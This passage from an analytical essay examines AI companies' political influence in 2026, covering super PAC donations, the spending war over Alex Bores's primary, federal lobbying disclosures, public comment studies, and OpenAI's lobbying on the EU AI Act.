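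Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists the committee's donors from official filings up to 31 March 2026. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. These four supplied more than 99% of the $75.5 million the committee had raised. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000.

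OpenAI is not among the top donors to Leading the Future. It supported the amended RAISE Act in December 2025, when the super PAC was already running advertisements against Alex Bores, one of the act's sponsors. The only link to OpenAI in the filings is the money Brockman gave personally, though critics often treat the super PAC as OpenAI's. OpenAI may have benefited from the advertisements without having to defend them.

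OpenAI's employees apparently thought Brockman's donations reflected on the company. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after many of them objected. Ron Conway, an investor who had also backed the group, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not donate again.

The two positions can also be reconciled. Someone who accepts a mild state law may still want to stop its author from writing a stricter one in Congress, and Bores wanted to go further than California had. The accommodation view predicts this behavior, so the money would be good evidence for that view if it had come from OpenAI.

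The filings leave out a lot. According to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), Leading the Future's network claimed in April to have raised more than $140 million. That was almost twice what the main committee had reported. Affiliated groups may have received the rest, or some of it may have been pledges, which donors can withdraw. One affiliate is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

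Leading the Future, the network's main committee, passes money to other committees, including Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. In early June 2026, its own record still showed no spending for or against any candidate, so someone who checked only that record would have missed the campaign against Bores. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an Intercept analysis that found the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

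### The groups on the other side

Public First, a rival network that supports stricter regulation, formed a few months after Leading the Future. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic had also given $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the network, before the New York primary in June.

Sledge writes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. The condition limits what Anthropic can be blamed for, but it does less to limit what the network can do. If Anthropic's gift pays for the nonprofit's staff and its advertising about legislation, other donors' money can go to campaigns.

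The table compares the two networks after the November 2026 elections. The spending and results come from NDTV Profit, which published them before the last races were called.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | One light federal framework | Stricter regulation |
| Main known gifts from AI developers or their executives | $25 million from Greg and Anna Brockman | $20 million from Anthropic, $1 million from Dario Amodei |
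| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its higher success rate doesn't show that its money was more effective. Sledge found that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general election races.

Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First matches its public support for regulation. The gift also helps test the accommodation view, since a company that wanted only the mildest possible laws would have little reason to fund a network that helps elect legislators who write stricter ones. But the network has other donors, and a reputation for funding safety campaigns may be worth $20 million to Anthropic. The gift also doesn't show how strict a law Anthropic would accept, because Public First can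 support any candidate who favours regulation, while the dispute over Anthropic's draft federal bill was about particular clauses.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8.15 million against him and groups with ties to Anthropic spent $19.26 million for him, according to AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. Sledge gives a lower total of $21.3 million, apparently because he counted only the two main networks. That was 42% of what the networks spent on primaries.

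Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June 2026, with 35.0% of the vote to Lasher's 39.1%. This is weak evidence that the advertisements worked, because Rogelberg reports that Lasher was expected to win and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York. AI safety groups supporting Bores also outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one. If the advertisements were meant to keep a supporter of AI regulation out of Congress, they failed, because Lasher promised to pursue much the same agenda as Bores. He told both companies that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you".

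The campaign may also have been aimed at other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to them. Leading the Future warns them that it will target anyone who pushes for regulation without the industry's input, and Public First promises to help those who do.

After Hochul proposed replacing the text of the RAISE Act, Bores said the advertisements were "a message to the governor" and that the donors wanted her to fear being next, Fox News reported. He described himself as the target of a $100 million campaign, but that figure was roughly the committee's initial funding and about 12 times what it eventually spent against him. A threat can influence a politician even if the money is never spent. But Hochul gave other reasons for her changes, and nothing on the record shows that she acted out of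 fear.

State votes are a better test of whether the threat worked. Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future would start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. The first three have since enacted frontier AI laws, and the Illinois House passed its audit requirement unanimously less than a month before the Bores primary. The super PAC evidently didn't deter legislators there from regulating frontier AI. It may still have led some of them to accept milder bills, but a final vote wouldn't show that.

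Campaign spending also didn't reliably lead candidates to agree with the groups that backed them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws, won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

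Even so, opponents of regulation need to persuade fewer senators than its supporters do. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out that a bill on AI needs 60 votes in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold 56 seats. Any 41 senators are therefore enough to block a bill or extract concessions.

### What lobbying reports disclose

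Companies that lobby the federal government must report each quarter how much they spent, which subjects they raised, and which chambers or agencies they contacted. The table gives the most recent totals, taken from Infobae for Anthropic and OpenAI, The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* for Google, and Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, for Meta. The bills come from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

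| Company | Quarter of 2026 | Total | Subjects include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July–September | $2.11 million | Kids Online Safety Act, AI Overwatch Act (export controls), Ratepayer Protection Act (electricity for data centres) |
| OpenAI | July–September | $1.53 million | Cybersecurity tests of frontier models, safety oversight, copyright, antitrust protection for sharing information |
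| Google | April–June | $3.57 million | Trade, China, taxes, export controls |
| Meta | July–September | $5.9 million | The same four subjects in the previous quarter |

Google and Meta lobby on many other parts of their business, so their larger totals don't mean that they care more about AI safety laws. The growth of the two smaller budgets is more informative. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and its lobbyists brought up AI safety standards with Congress, the White House and the Commerce Department.

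OpenAI's interest in antitrust protection is weak evidence for the shared-rules view, since a company that planned only to race would gain little from an exemption. But an exemption could also help companies that want to coordinate for less public-spirited reasons.

Totals for lobbying spending can differ between sources. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, put the combined third-quarter spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, but the companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods.

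A bigger problem is that the reports list the subjects a company lobbied on but not whether it supported or opposed a particular clause, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out. Anthropic was showing members of Congress its own draft bill that autumn, but the public learned the bill's contents only because Politico published it. A lobbying report would have looked the same if the company had asked for one sentence to be deleted from someone else's bill.

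Federal reports also leave out state lobbying, where most of the bargaining over these bills took place. In New York, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) found that Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had concentrated their spending on bills such as the RAISE Act while Hochul was deciding whether to sign it. Neither joined OpenAI and Anthropic in praising the law when she did. Their spending shows that they cared about the outcome, which their public statements didn't show.

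Some contacts between companies and officials never appear in public records. Under federal law, an employee who spends less than a fifth of their working time on lobbying generally doesn't have to register as a lobbyist, so a chief executive can call a senator without being named in lobbying disclosures. If a governor's aide asks a company what terms it would accept, there may be no public record of the answer.

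### Comments that anyone can read

Federal agencies publish the written comments they receive, so researchers can measure what companies submit. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 40 requests for comment on AI from 10 federal agencies to find out whether companies use their technical knowledge to dominate the evidence regulators see.

The study began with 13,698 comments and removed short ones, near-duplicates from mass campaigns, and files that couldn't be analysed, leaving 2,664. It used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the model's accuracy against hand-labelled comments. It then sorted the sources into research, legal citations, government documents and websites, and the commenters into six groups, including businesses, trade associations, universities and civil society.

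In comments of the same length, businesses cited significantly less research and law than universities, governments and civil society groups did. Tran and colleagues concluded that public comments alone probably do not give companies control of the information regulators rely on.

This is narrow evidence against one version of the capture view. The study counted citations, so it doesn't show what companies asked for or whether agencies agreed. It also covered federal agencies, while the main bills went through state legislatures. And a company has little reason to put valuable private information in a document its rivals can read when it could share it in a meeting.

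Tran and colleagues also cite Love's analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of the times that agencies referred to comments, they did not change the binding text, and they often cited comments they went on to reject. A company's name in an official document is therefore poor evidence that the company got what it wanted.

### Europe's paper trail

*TIME* obtained documents on OpenAI's lobbying over the EU's AI Act through freedom of information requests to the European Commission, and published them in June 2023. At the time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was travelling the world calling for AI regulation.

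In a paper sent to EU officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued against treating general-purpose systems as "high risk", a category with strict duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. It wrote that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not a high-risk system by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave general-purpose systems a separate, lighter set of duties instead of automatically classing them as high risk. OpenAI told *TIME* that it supported those lighter duties.

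The paper shows that OpenAI made a specific request before the outcome was known. No comparable document has become public for the cuts to SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The paper doesn't prove that OpenAI caused the change, since Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments. It also doesn't show that Altman was insincere, because someone can want regulation and still think one category is wrong.

The EU then had to explain in detail how developers could meet their duties, so independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final version in July 2025. The third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks developers had to assess to an optional list. Civil society groups criticised this change as a concession to industry.

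OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the final code, though Google warned that the AI Act and the code could slow Europe's development of AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

Signing the code was in one respect a small commitment, because the AI Act binds a developer whether or not it signs. The code mainly offers an easier way to prove compliance. Meta's refusal is more revealing, because Meta gave up that advantage. The refusal also fits Meta's opposition to SB 1047 and its funding of campaigns against regulation. xAI's choice is consistent with Elon Musk's support for SB 1047, which also focused on catastrophic risks.

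The European safety chapter requires outside evaluations of the most powerful models, except where a developer can show that a model is similar to one already known to be safe or can't find a qualified evaluator. OpenAI and Google accepted this requirement in 2025, then opposed the Massachusetts evaluations in 2026. The Massachusetts version also required a fixed schedule and published findings, so the companies may have objected only to those additions. Legislators could test this by offering the companies the European wording.
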